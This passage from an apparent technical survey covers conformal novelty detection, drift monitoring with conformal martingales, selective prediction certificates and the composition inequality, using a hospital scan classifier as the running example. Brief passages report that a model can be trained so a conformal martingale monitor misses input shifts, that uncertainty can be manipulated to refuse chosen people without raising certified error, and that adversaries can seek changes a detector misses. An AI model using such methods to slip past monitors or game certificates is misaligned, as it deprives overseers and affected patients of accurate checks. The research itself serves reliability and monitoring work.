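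A very large shift can leave the distribution of a score unchanged. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulates pairs of an input x and a correct answer y, both normally distributed with mean 0 and a correlation of one half. The score is the true model's probability density of y given x. Halfway through the simulation, the average pair moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10), which separates the new data completely from the old. The p-values remain uniform because the score depends only on y − x/2, which has the same distribution before and after the shift. A monitor using the same score easily detects a smaller move, to (2, 2).

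The detector's failure to notice the change is harmless in this simulation because the rule linking x to y is the same and the model captures that rule everywhere, so its predictions stay as good as before. Hallberg Szabadváry is concerned that someone who knows which score is used could look for other changes the detector would miss, and that the best score for prediction can be a poor one for detection.

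### Familiar inputs that drift

So far, familiar scans have always come from P. Now suppose they change without affecting the classifier's accuracy, for example because of a new brightness setting. Before the change, the detector's scores for familiar scans follow a standard normal distribution, and the hospital sets the threshold at −1.64, so that 5% of these scans score below it. Scores for unfamiliar scans have the same spread but are centred at −3. The table shows what happens if the new setting moves every score by one standard deviation.

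| Change in all scores | Familiar scans flagged | Unfamiliar scans missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| One standard deviation lower | 26% | 1% |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.4% | 36% |

When scores fall, the classifier abstains on a quarter of the ordinary scans, and the staff will notice. A rise in scores is more dangerous. The miss rate quadruples, but the number of flags drops almost to zero, as it would if the detector were working well on an easy set of patients.

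If the hospital knows how the familiar scans have changed, it can correct the p-values with the density ratio that section 1 used to reweight test results. Let w be the weight of a scan, meaning how much more common such a scan is among familiar scans now than it was under P. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the weighted p-value, which replaces counts of scans with sums of weights:

p = (w of the new scan + total w of calibration scans scoring at or below it) / (w of the new scan + total w of all calibration scans)

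If scores fall by one standard deviation and the scans don't otherwise change, a scan with score s gets weight e^(−s − 1/2). A calibration scan at the old threshold of −1.64 then counts as about 3.1 scans, and one with a score of 0 counts as 0.6. The threshold moves down to about −2.64, and the false alarm rate returns to 5%.

The correction reduces the effective size of the calibration set, since most of the total weight falls on a few scans. By the usual measure, 999 calibration scans are worth about 367 equally weighted ones after a drift of one standard deviation, and only 18 after a drift of two. The proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also no longer applies, because weighting can destroy the kind of dependence it relies on. *Almost Controlled* (2026) derives bounds on the false discovery rate for weighted p-values, but with small calibration sets they often exceed 100%, which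 makes them uninformative. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem with a different procedure, which controls the false discovery rate if the drift is known exactly.

As with test results, weighting cannot account for inputs that P never produces, and Hennhöfer and colleagues explicitly state that the method requires inputs P can produce. The hospital installed the detector for truly new inputs, which do not meet this condition.

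In practice, engineers estimate the weights by comparing calibration scans with recent ones, which include unfamiliar scans, and this can stop the detector from flagging the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a new kind of scan gets an estimated weight of 1,000, while the 999 calibration scans have a total weight of 999. The numerator of the new scan's p-value includes its own weight, so the p-value is at least 1,000/1,999, or about 50%, and the detector cannot flag the scan however low it scores. In effect, the weighted p-value now tests whether the scan comes from Q, which is true of every scan in use. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes a randomised version that removes this lower limit on p, but whether the detector flags such a scan then depends partly on a random number. To estimate the right weights, engineers would first need someone to sort the recent scans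 into familiar and unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set

The calibration set may contain unfamiliar scans that nobody noticed. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration scans are corrupted, and the detector scores every corrupted scan lower than every sound one. At a 1% threshold, it will flag no sound scans. It will flag a new corrupted scan only if that scan's score is among the ten lowest of the 51 corrupted scans, including the new one, which has a probability of about 20%. The detector will therefore miss about 80% of corrupted scans, even though 95% of the calibration set is clean.

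Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect with photographs of ordinary objects and six sources of unfamiliar images. With a threshold of 1% and 5% of the calibration images contaminated, the average false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, and the detector caught about half as many unfamiliar images as with clean calibration data. They also prove that contamination lowers the false alarm rate whenever the unnoticed outliers tend to look less familiar than the genuine calibration data. If the outliers look more familiar, the false alarm rate can rise instead, which Bashari and colleagues consider uncommon unless an adversary is involved.

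Deleting the most suspicious calibration scans raises the false alarm rate, because some of them are ordinary scans that happen to score low. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the most suspicious 5% of the images, the rate rose to 3.6%. They had more success having an annotator check the 50 most suspicious images and removing only the confirmed outliers. This kept the false alarm rate at 0.8% and recovered about four-fifths of the lost detections. Calibrating only on a small, fully checked set was useless, because 50 images are too few to produce a p-value as low as 1%.

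### Novelties unlike those used for tuning

Engineers often choose or train a detector using sample outliers, such as blurred images. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, note that a detector trained this way may not generalise to other kinds of unfamiliar input, as happened with the "anything else" class in the previous section. The false alarm guarantee doesn't reveal this problem, because it also holds for a detector tuned on the wrong outliers.

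In the normal example, the detector misses about 1% of the sample outliers if their scores are centred at −4. If a new disease produces scores centred at −1, the detector flags only 26% of those scans. It flags the same share of familiar scans when their scores drift down by one standard deviation. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a group of scans with scores centred at −1 comes from ordinary patients under a new brightness setting or from patients with a disease that the classifier has never seen.

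An input can also be unusual only in its context. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the example of a financial transaction that is common in general but very odd for a particular group of customers. Their method compares each input mainly with reference data from similar contexts. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate when the mix of contexts is the same in the reference data and in use. In their experiments, the method also tolerated some change in that mix.

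A detector can avoid guessing by learning from the unfamiliar inputs it meets in use. Lee and colleagues describe AdaDetect, an earlier method that sets aside some reference data as examples of familiar inputs, mixes the calibration data with the new inputs, and trains a classifier to separate the set-aside examples from the mixture. If the new inputs include a cluster of unusual ones, the classifier can learn to recognise them. The p-values remain valid because the training treats calibration and new inputs in the mixture identically. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) goes further with a method that learns where outliers cluster, for instance at certain times or places. But such methods need a batch with enough unfamiliar inputs to learn from, so they help little with the first patient with a new disease.

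### Monitoring a stream

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 100 of every 10,000 familiar scans, so a few flags are weak evidence that the stream has changed. A conformal martingale accumulates the evidence across scans. The standard explanation is a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the next p-value will be small. In one bet that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, a p-value of p multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 1 halves it.

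If the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. A hospital that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would trigger the alarm, since they turn one dollar into 125. Other monitors control the average time until the first false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends that standard where occasional false alarms are tolerable.

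Choosing the comparison group is difficult. The original method ranks each new score among all earlier ones, including those from the stream, which makes the p-values independent as long as the distribution doesn't change. After a shift, however, the shifted scores join the comparison group, and later ones begin to look ordinary. A fixed calibration set prevents this, but any sampling error in that set then affects every p-value. If the true false alarm rate at the 1% threshold happens to be 1.4%, a gambler can profit from the difference indefinitely even though the distribution hasn't changed.

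Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use an existing remedy that applies a penalty to every bet. The penalty is large enough to cover the likely error in the calibration set, so the gambler profits only from larger deviations. With 999 calibration scans and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the penalty cancels any profit unless the average p-value differs from one half by more than 0.043. A drift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which raises the false alarm rate at a 5% threshold to about 6%, moves the average by only 0.028, so this monitor could not detect it reliably even in an endless stream. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each possible rank from the ranks seen so far.

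A long quiet period also makes the monitor slow. With the 0.5/√p bet, the gambler typically loses about 18% of the capital on each familiar scan, so almost nothing remains after a few hundred, and the gambler must win back the loss after a shift before the monitor can raise an alarm. Liu and colleagues divide the initial dollar among many gamblers who start at different times, so one of them starts just after the shift with a full share. The delay before an alarm then grows only logarithmically with the length of the quiet period, and they prove that no method with the same control of false alarms can do fundamentally better. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, their monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier monitors.

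All of this assumes that successive scores are independent or at least exchangeable, but scores from data that arrive over time often are neither. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied a martingale that monitors forecasts of the next 96 values of a time series. Forecasts made at successive steps share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly related. In a simulation where nothing changed, a 5% limit on false alarms should have produced no more than about 3 alarms in 60 runs. There were 2 or 3 when every forecast had fresh noise, but 58 or 59 when the forecasts shared target values. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee but meant discarding 95 of every 96 scores.

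On five real data streams, the monitor that Han and colleagues tested gave at least one alarm in every run without injected errors. They also found that the monitor could miss a lasting change when the forecasting model kept learning from recent errors. The model adapted within 96 steps, so its errors returned to normal before the monitor could accumulate much evidence. The errors of an unchanged copy of the model stayed high and would have revealed the change.

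Engineers can train a model so that a conformal martingale doesn't detect a shift in its inputs. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trained a simulated robot on demonstrations in which the colour of the table changed from time to time, and penalised features that would let a conformal martingale detect the changes. The aim was to make the robot ignore colour so that it would work with tables of other colours, and it did. But a monitor that reads those features will raise no alarm when the colour changes, and the lack of an alarm shows only that the features are stable.

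### Checking the detector

A martingale can show that a detector's calibration is out of date, but it also relies on a reference set and an independence assumption. Checking those requires another test and more data that somebody believes to be familiar. Weighted p-values need a sample of current familiar scans, and a cleaned calibration set needs an annotator. Each check on the detector depends on reference data that need checking too. This chain of checks ends only when a person examines recent inputs and decides which are familiar, or when the hospital accepts an assumption without testing it.

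Examining inputs works well for finding false alarms, which are all among the flagged scans, but misses are among the scans that the system answered. Suppose radiologists examine 150 randomly chosen unflagged scans and find nothing unfamiliar. By the same arithmetic as for the classifier, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2% of its unflagged scans are unfamiliar. But if only 1% of all scans are unfamiliar, a detector that misses all of them also meets that limit. To estimate the miss rate, the hospital needs a sample of unfamiliar scans, and it would have to examine about 15,000 random scans to find 150. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar scan that arrived during that period, and a new disease may not resemble any of them.

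## Certifying the error rate on the inputs a system answers

A novelty detector does not prevent errors on familiar inputs. An ambiguous scan from P should not trigger the detector, but the classifier may still misread it. Selective prediction lets the system abstain when its confidence in an answer is low, whether or not the input is familiar. Suppose for now that the deployment distribution Q is the same as P. The hospital then has to decide when the classifier should answer and how to certify the error rate of its answers.

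### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, for instance because a radiologist has to read the scan. Let p be the probability that the classifier's preferred label for a scan is correct. Answering then costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c, so answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. It picks the option with the lower expected loss for every scan, so no other rule has a lower average loss. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "tumour" if the probability of a tumour is at least 80%, answers "no tumour" if it is at most 20%, and abstains in between. If c is one half or more, a classifier with two labels never needs to abstain, because the more likely label is right at least half the time.

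*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, a tumour probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. But the classifier must still determine whether the probability is above or below 80%, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks.

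Each answered scan has an error probability of at most c, and the average over answered scans is usually lower. For example, if there are 1,000 scans, the classifier might have a 99% chance of being right on each of 700, a 90% chance on each of 200 and a 60% chance on each of 100. With c = 0.2, it answers the first 900 and makes about 27 errors, or 3%. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that the error rate among answers is at most c if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right on 90% of the scans to which it assigns a probability of 90%, and likewise for every other probability. This follows because an average of numbers no greater than c is also no greater than c. Calibration is a strong assumption, and the hospital would have to check it with data.

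The penalties can also be hard to set. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where it is unclear how large the penalty for the handover should be. They instead fix a maximum error rate and look for the rule that lets the system answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

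### Selective error and joint error

That maximum could apply to the joint error, measured over all scans, or to the selective error, measured only over those the system answers. The two are related by

selective error = joint error / answer rate

In the example above, the joint error is 2.7%, the answer rate is 90% and the selective error is 3%. A doctor who receives an answer needs to know the selective error, which is close to the joint error when the system answers most inputs but can be much higher when it answers few. A system that answers 100 of 10,000 scans and gets 30 of them wrong has a joint error of 0.3% and a selective error of 30%. Any system that answers fewer than 1% of its inputs has a joint error below 1%, even if every answer is wrong.

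A higher confidence threshold can only remove answers, so it never raises the joint error, but it can raise the selective error. Suppose a classifier misreads scans blurred by metal implants and is very confident about them. At a threshold of 0.90 it might answer 1,000 scans with 20 errors, a selective error of 2%. At 0.99 it might answer only 200 of those scans with 10 errors, a selective error of 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that standard conformal techniques cannot control selective accuracy because they rely on the error rate falling steadily as the threshold becomes stricter.

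*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gets around the problem by giving each scan a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention, where α is the highest acceptable selective error. This is the cost in Chow's rule with c = α. The average loss is

joint error + α × (1 − answer rate)

which is at most α exactly when the joint error is at most α times the answer rate, and so when the selective error is at most α. The paper then bounds the selective error using the stability of the procedure that chooses the threshold. Like set coverage, the resulting guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

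### Certifying one threshold

A hospital with a single calibration set may prefer the nested kind of guarantee, for example that with 95% confidence the selective error is at most 1%. It first chooses a confidence score, such as the maximum softmax probability, and a threshold above which the classifier answers. It then runs the classifier on labelled calibration scans from P and counts the errors k among the n scans that the classifier answers. These n scans are independent draws from the part of P on which the classifier answers, so k follows a binomial distribution. Although n varies between calibration sets, the bound is valid for every value of n.

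The hospital then calculates the same binomial bound as in Langford's tutorial, usually called the Clopper–Pearson bound, but with the n answered scans in place of all m test scans. It can issue the certificate if the bound is at most 1%, or equivalently if

Pr(k or fewer errors in n answers, when the error rate is 1%) ≤ 5%

With no errors, the left-hand side is 0.99^n. This is 5.004% for n = 298 and 4.95% for n = 299, so the hospital needs 299 answered scans. With one error it needs 473, and with two it needs 628. Scans on which the classifier abstains don't count towards these totals. If the classifier answers 60% of scans, the hospital has to label about 500 to get 299 answers, and if it answers 10%, about 3,000.

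The certificate is valid for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to a low answer rate. A good score ranks inputs accurately by their chance of error. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for a classifier of ImageNet photographs. One was the maximum softmax probability, and the other measured how much the prediction varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the classifier answered 60% of the images, its selective error was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that better calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. If recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, the classifier will still answer the same inputs at any given answer rate.

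### Trying several thresholds

The hospital will rarely know in advance which threshold to test. If it tries twenty and uses any that passes, each test has up to a 5% chance of certifying a threshold that is too lenient, and the combined risk can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the twenty tests, so each gets 0.25%. Certifying a 1% limit on the error rate then requires 597 error-free answers instead of 299.

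Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound on the error rate is below the limit, it tries a more lenient threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. Each test halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples require 13 tests, and each test gets one thirteenth of the permitted risk of a false guarantee.

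They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered them all. They used half of roughly 10,000 images to choose the threshold and the other half to check the result, and allowed a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. With the error rate limited to 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the second half and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96% and was wrong on 4.9%. On ImageNet, they certified a 2% error rate with the classifier answering almost 60% of images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among its five best guesses.

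Their proof has a weakness. It adds up the risks of the 13 tests as if the thresholds were fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses each later threshold based on earlier results on the same images. A cautious user could correct for every threshold the search might reach, which would lower the answer rate somewhat.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the selective error exceeds the limit, and the p-value is the binomial probability in the formula above. The user can apply the Bonferroni correction or use fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction. This method tests the thresholds in a preset order, typically from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold whose error exceeds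 the limit only if the first such threshold in the list passes. Because the order is fixed, that threshold doesn't depend on the calibration data, so it passes with probability at most 5%.

Fixed-sequence testing can fail at the strictest thresholds because the system answers few inputs there. If the system answers only 50 calibration scans at the first threshold, that threshold cannot pass a test for a 1% limit even if all 50 answers are correct, and the procedure stops there. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 answered images in their ImageNet experiment, which had a looser limit of 15%. They also describe a version that starts from several points in the list of thresholds and divides the permitted risk among them.

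### Whether the data can yield a certificate

A system can meet the limit and still fail certification. Suppose the hospital has 299 answered scans and the classifier's true selective error is 0.5%, half the limit. The chance of no errors in 299 answers is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so the hospital will fail to certify this classifier about 78% of the time.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the probability of obtaining a certificate its availability. They calculate it by finding the largest number of errors that would still pass the test, and then the probability that a system with a given true error rate makes no more than that. In their main example, the limit on selective error is 10%, the true rate is 5%, and the permitted risk of a false certificate is 5%. An 80% chance of obtaining the certificate then requires 179 answered examples. The test allows up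 to 11 errors in that sample, and a system with a 5% error rate makes about nine on average.

A system with a single certificate can still have a high error rate for a particular group of patients, so a hospital may want a certificate for each group. If the 5% risk has to cover fifty certificates together, the Bonferroni correction leaves 0.1% for each, so each group needs 450 answered examples, or 22,500 in total. The number needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, reaching 600 for five hundred groups.

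The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more. With fifty groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% narrows the gap from five percentage points to one and increases the requirement from 450 to 13,407 answered examples per group, about 30 times as many. Most of this increase arises because sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one-fifth as wide requires roughly 25 times as much data. Improving the classifier or abstaining more often can therefore be easier than collecting enough labels to certify a system that barely meets the limit.

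Priye and colleagues also measured the share of inputs that a system could answer under a certificate in four applications, using one trained model per application. The table gives the average share, first with a single certificate for all inputs and then with a separate certificate for each group, such as a type of skin lesion or a genre of film.

| System (accuracy without abstention) | 20% limit, single | 20% limit, per group | 10% limit, single | 10% limit, per group |
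|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calling software tools (83%) | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation (89%) | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesion classification (86%) | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendation (76%) | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

The tool-calling model has an overall error rate of 17%, so it would meet a 20% limit without ever abstaining. But its certified answer rate is only 79%, probably because a three-point margin is often too small to certify. Using more certificates can raise the answer rate, since each group can have its own threshold. For film recommendation under the 20% limit, two certificates raised the answer rate from 65% to 79%, but eighteen lowered it to 47%.

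One way to certify more traffic is to merge groups. In simulations, Priye and colleagues found that the best merger they could compute from the true error rates raised the certified answer rate by 16 percentage points over a simple merger into units of similar size. Planning from estimated error rates gained only half a point, because the planner often chose groupings that looked good by chance. In another set of simulations, they used one part of the planning data to propose groupings and another to choose among them, which gained 6 points. But mergers can combine groups that ought to stay separate. When they allowed mergers only within the existing categories of a dataset of user requests, the certified answer rate fell by 17 to 25 points.

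The hospital must fix the grouping, the confidence score and the order of the thresholds before it draws the certification sample. The sample must also come from the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, because the certificate does not cover answers given after that distribution shifts.

A certificate also does not restrict whom the system may refuse to answer. Rabanser shows that a developer can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service to chosen people while keeping its accuracy high. This would not show up in the selective error, which is computed only on the inputs the model answers.

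### Prediction sets on answered inputs

Set coverage raises the same problem as joint error. Suppose a hospital computes 95% prediction sets for 1,000 scans with the labels "tumour" and "no tumour", and acts only on sets with a single label. About 50 of the 1,000 sets will miss the correct answer. A set with both labels cannot miss, so if 800 sets contain both and the rest contain one, all 50 misses are among the 200 sets the hospital uses. Its error rate on those is 25%, even though the 95% guarantee holds. The guarantee limits misses to 5% of all scans, and dividing that 5% by the answer rate gives the limit for the scans the hospital acts on.

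Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an earlier analysis of drug candidates in which the prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%. More than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. Both rates can hold if such sets are rare. If they make up 3% of all sets, for example, a 30% miss rate among them adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate.

The scans that the system answers are not exchangeable with the full calibration set, as the conformal argument would require. The hospital can restore the guarantee by comparing them only with calibration scans that the system would also have answered. This is simple if the decision to answer depends only on the scan, for example on whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the classifier would answer 199 of 999 calibration scans. The hospital ignores the other 800 and uses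 the 190th smallest of the 199 scores as the threshold for its prediction sets. A newly answered scan is exchangeable with those 199, so by the usual ranking argument the prediction sets have at least 95% coverage on answered scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that the same approach works for any selection rule that treats all the data points, including the new one, symmetrically.

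The rule "answer if the set contains one label" is harder to handle, because the sets depend on the calibration data. Jin and Ren's method swaps the new scan with each calibration scan in turn and applies the rule again. It adds a calibration scan to the reference set if the rule would have selected that scan in the new scan's place. Since the new scan's correct label is unknown, the method repeats this for each possible label. The resulting sets have the target coverage among selected scans if the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration data.

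Jin and Ren tested the method on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They selected patients whose preliminary prediction interval was at most five days wide, as a hospital might if it treated narrow intervals as reliable. Ordinary conformal intervals could fall short of their stated coverage for these patients, while the new method reached it by widening the intervals. Selection can also raise coverage. In an experiment on drug candidates, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets was too low for the candidates with the lowest predicted activity and too high for those with the highest. Using a different conformal score reversed this pattern.

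The repair has two drawbacks. A small reference set makes the threshold imprecise, and with fewer than 19 scans in it, a 95% prediction set has to contain every possible answer. Recalibration can also undo the reason for selecting a scan. The hospital might choose a scan because its preliminary set contained only "tumour", and the recalibrated set might then contain both labels.

In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) address this by reporting a set only when it is informative, for example when it is small enough. They control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the correct answer. This guarantee is weaker for small batches, because a batch with no reported sets counts as free of error. Jin and Ren point out that for a single scan, the false coverage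 rate is the probability that the system reports a set and the set is wrong. This is the joint error again, which any ordinary 95% prediction set already keeps below 5%.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to answer and a second to determine the size of their prediction sets. It searches for the pair that gives the smallest sets while meeting a minimum answer rate and a limit on errors among the answered inputs. With only the error limit, the system could abstain on almost every input or list every label.

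These methods are harder to apply when scans arrive one at a time and earlier decisions affect later ones. For example, if a hospital answers more scans automatically once its radiologists have a full workload, the same scan may get an automatic answer in the afternoon but not in the morning. The order of the scans then matters, which violates the symmetry the earlier repairs need. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) develops a permutation test for such cases.

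## What a detector and a guarantee prove together

The hospital can now certify its classifier's error rate on scans from P and control how often its detector flags such scans. It combines the two because it hopes to learn something about scans from Q. The argument has three premises:

1. The system's joint error on P is below a certified limit.
2. The detector catches the inputs on which that certificate fails.
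3. The rule linking inputs to correct answers is the same under P and Q.

If all three hold, the joint error on Q should be small. Its size depends on what "catches" and "fails" mean, and an inequality defines both exactly.

### The composition inequality

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an input x under P and Q, and let e(x) be the probability that the system answers x and gets it wrong. Since the labelling rule has not changed, e(x) is the same under both distributions. The joint error on Q is the sum of q(x)e(x) over all inputs.

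Now choose a number L and split this sum by the density ratio q(x)/p(x). Where the ratio is at most L, q(x) is at most L × p(x), so these inputs contribute at most L times the joint error on P. Where the ratio is above L, the worst case is that every answer is wrong, so these inputs contribute at most the share of traffic they make up when the system answers them. Together this gives

joint error on Q ≤ L × joint error on P + share of deployment inputs that are answered and have a density ratio above L

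*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) gives the general form of this inequality, which information theorists call the strong converse lemma.

Suppose the joint error on P is 1% and L is 3. An input counts as novel if its density ratio is above 3. If 10% of the traffic is novel and the detector misses 20% of the novel inputs, the joint error on Q is at most 3 × 1% + 10% × 20%, or 5%. With a 5% false alarm rate on the remaining traffic, the system answers 87.5% of all inputs, as in the example in section 1. Its selective error is then at most 5%/87.5%, or about 5.7%.

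If all of the traffic is novel and the detector misses 95% of it, the bound on the joint error becomes 3% + 95%, or 98%. The system answers 95% of inputs, so every answer could be wrong under this bound. The hospital's measurements on P have not changed. As section 3 explained, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can miss this many novel inputs if they score like familiar ones.

The inequality holds for every L, but a badly chosen L can make the bound useless. In the earlier example of covariate shift, older patients made up 20% of P and 70% of Q, which is a ratio of 3.5, and the classifier erred on 2% of P. With L = 3.5 and no abstention, the bound is 7%, while the true error is 4.5%. With L = 3, all the older patients count as novel and the bound rises to 76%. Liu, Fan and Gündüz prove a tighter version that counts only the excess of q(x) over L × p(x). For the older patients, this excess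 is 70% − 3 × 20% = 10%, so the bound at L = 3 falls to 16%.

### Why calibration bounds only the first term

The hospital chooses L, and it can certify the joint error on P by applying the binomial bound from section 4 to all of its labelled calibration scans, not only the answered ones. So it knows the first term, apart from the usual risk that the sample is misleading.

The second term depends on which inputs the system receives in use and which of them the detector lets through. The patients with metal implants from the earlier example make up 2% of P, and the classifier always misreads their scans. A specialist clinic that sees only such patients has a density ratio of 50. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could flag all of these scans or none of them. If it flags none, every answer at the clinic is wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction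 in Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in thresholds calibrated on all inputs together, which can satisfy the limit in a majority group and violate it entirely in a minority group.

Rarer kinds of scan may be missing from the calibration data. If a certain artefact occurs in one scan in 10,000 under P, a set of 999 calibration scans has a 90% chance of containing none. The hospital could certify the classifier, calibrate the detector and then receive scans from a Q in which every scan has the artefact. An adversary can look for such inputs.

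More calibration scans from P would eventually reveal this artefact, but they would not reveal scans that P never produces. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove a general version of this limit. Their goal is to learn a classifier and a rejection rule that come close to the best possible trade-off between errors on familiar inputs and acceptance of unfamiliar ones. If the learner has at least two rejection rules to choose from and is trained only on familiar data, no sample size is enough for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the problem by giving the algorithm unlabelled inputs from Q before it decides where to abstain. Their bounds hold for any Q, under a restriction on the labelling rule.

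The density ratio also depends on Q, but most detectors score an input without using Q. The 200 near-copies of one ordinary scan from section 2 have a very large density ratio, yet the detector scores each one as in-distribution. If the classifier gets that scan wrong, it makes the same error on all 200 copies.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

The derivation used the third premise when it gave e(x) the same value under P and Q. Suppose the inputs stay the same but a new grading scale changes the correct label on some scans. Every density ratio is 1, so with L = 1 the second term is zero and the inequality would cap the joint error at 1%. If the system answers scans whose correct label has changed, and these make up 30% of the traffic, the true joint error is at least 29%.

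The inequality holds again if we add a third term, the share of inputs that the system answers and whose correct answer has changed. An answer that is wrong under the new scale either was already wrong under the old one or was given to an input in this group. But the hospital needs fresh labels to estimate the new term, and a better detector would not help.

### Familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong

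A detector that recognises novelty perfectly still misses the model's errors on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and ran two networks on every pair. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector. On images of new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It did worse on images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and on adversarial images.

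The result refutes the idea that novelty detection finds errors, but it is consistent with the inequality, whose first term covers errors on familiar inputs. The exact percentage is also a poor guide to a detector's usefulness elsewhere, because it depends on the mix of images. If 50 of 100 images are of new classes, on which the model is always wrong, and the model misclassifies 8% of the other 50, then 4 of its 54 errors, or about 7%, are on familiar images. With fewer new images, the perfect detector would catch a smaller share of the errors even though it still detected every new image.

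An input can also be novel without looking unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident output but do not activate the internal features the model's predictions normally rely on. Its proposed monitor checks for those features and discards the prediction if they are absent. Errors on such inputs fall under the second term if the density ratio is high and under the first otherwise, and the hospital cannot tell from the image which applies.

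### Harmless novelty

The model may answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The second term of the inequality counts every novel input that gets through as an error, so the inequality can greatly overstate the errors of a model that generalises well.

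Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the downside of such rejections in a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the model on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway or located it too imprecisely. The first of three monitors checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the engineers had designed the system for. The second flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third compared the model's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

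The table converts their results into the measures used here.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images that the model got wrong | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

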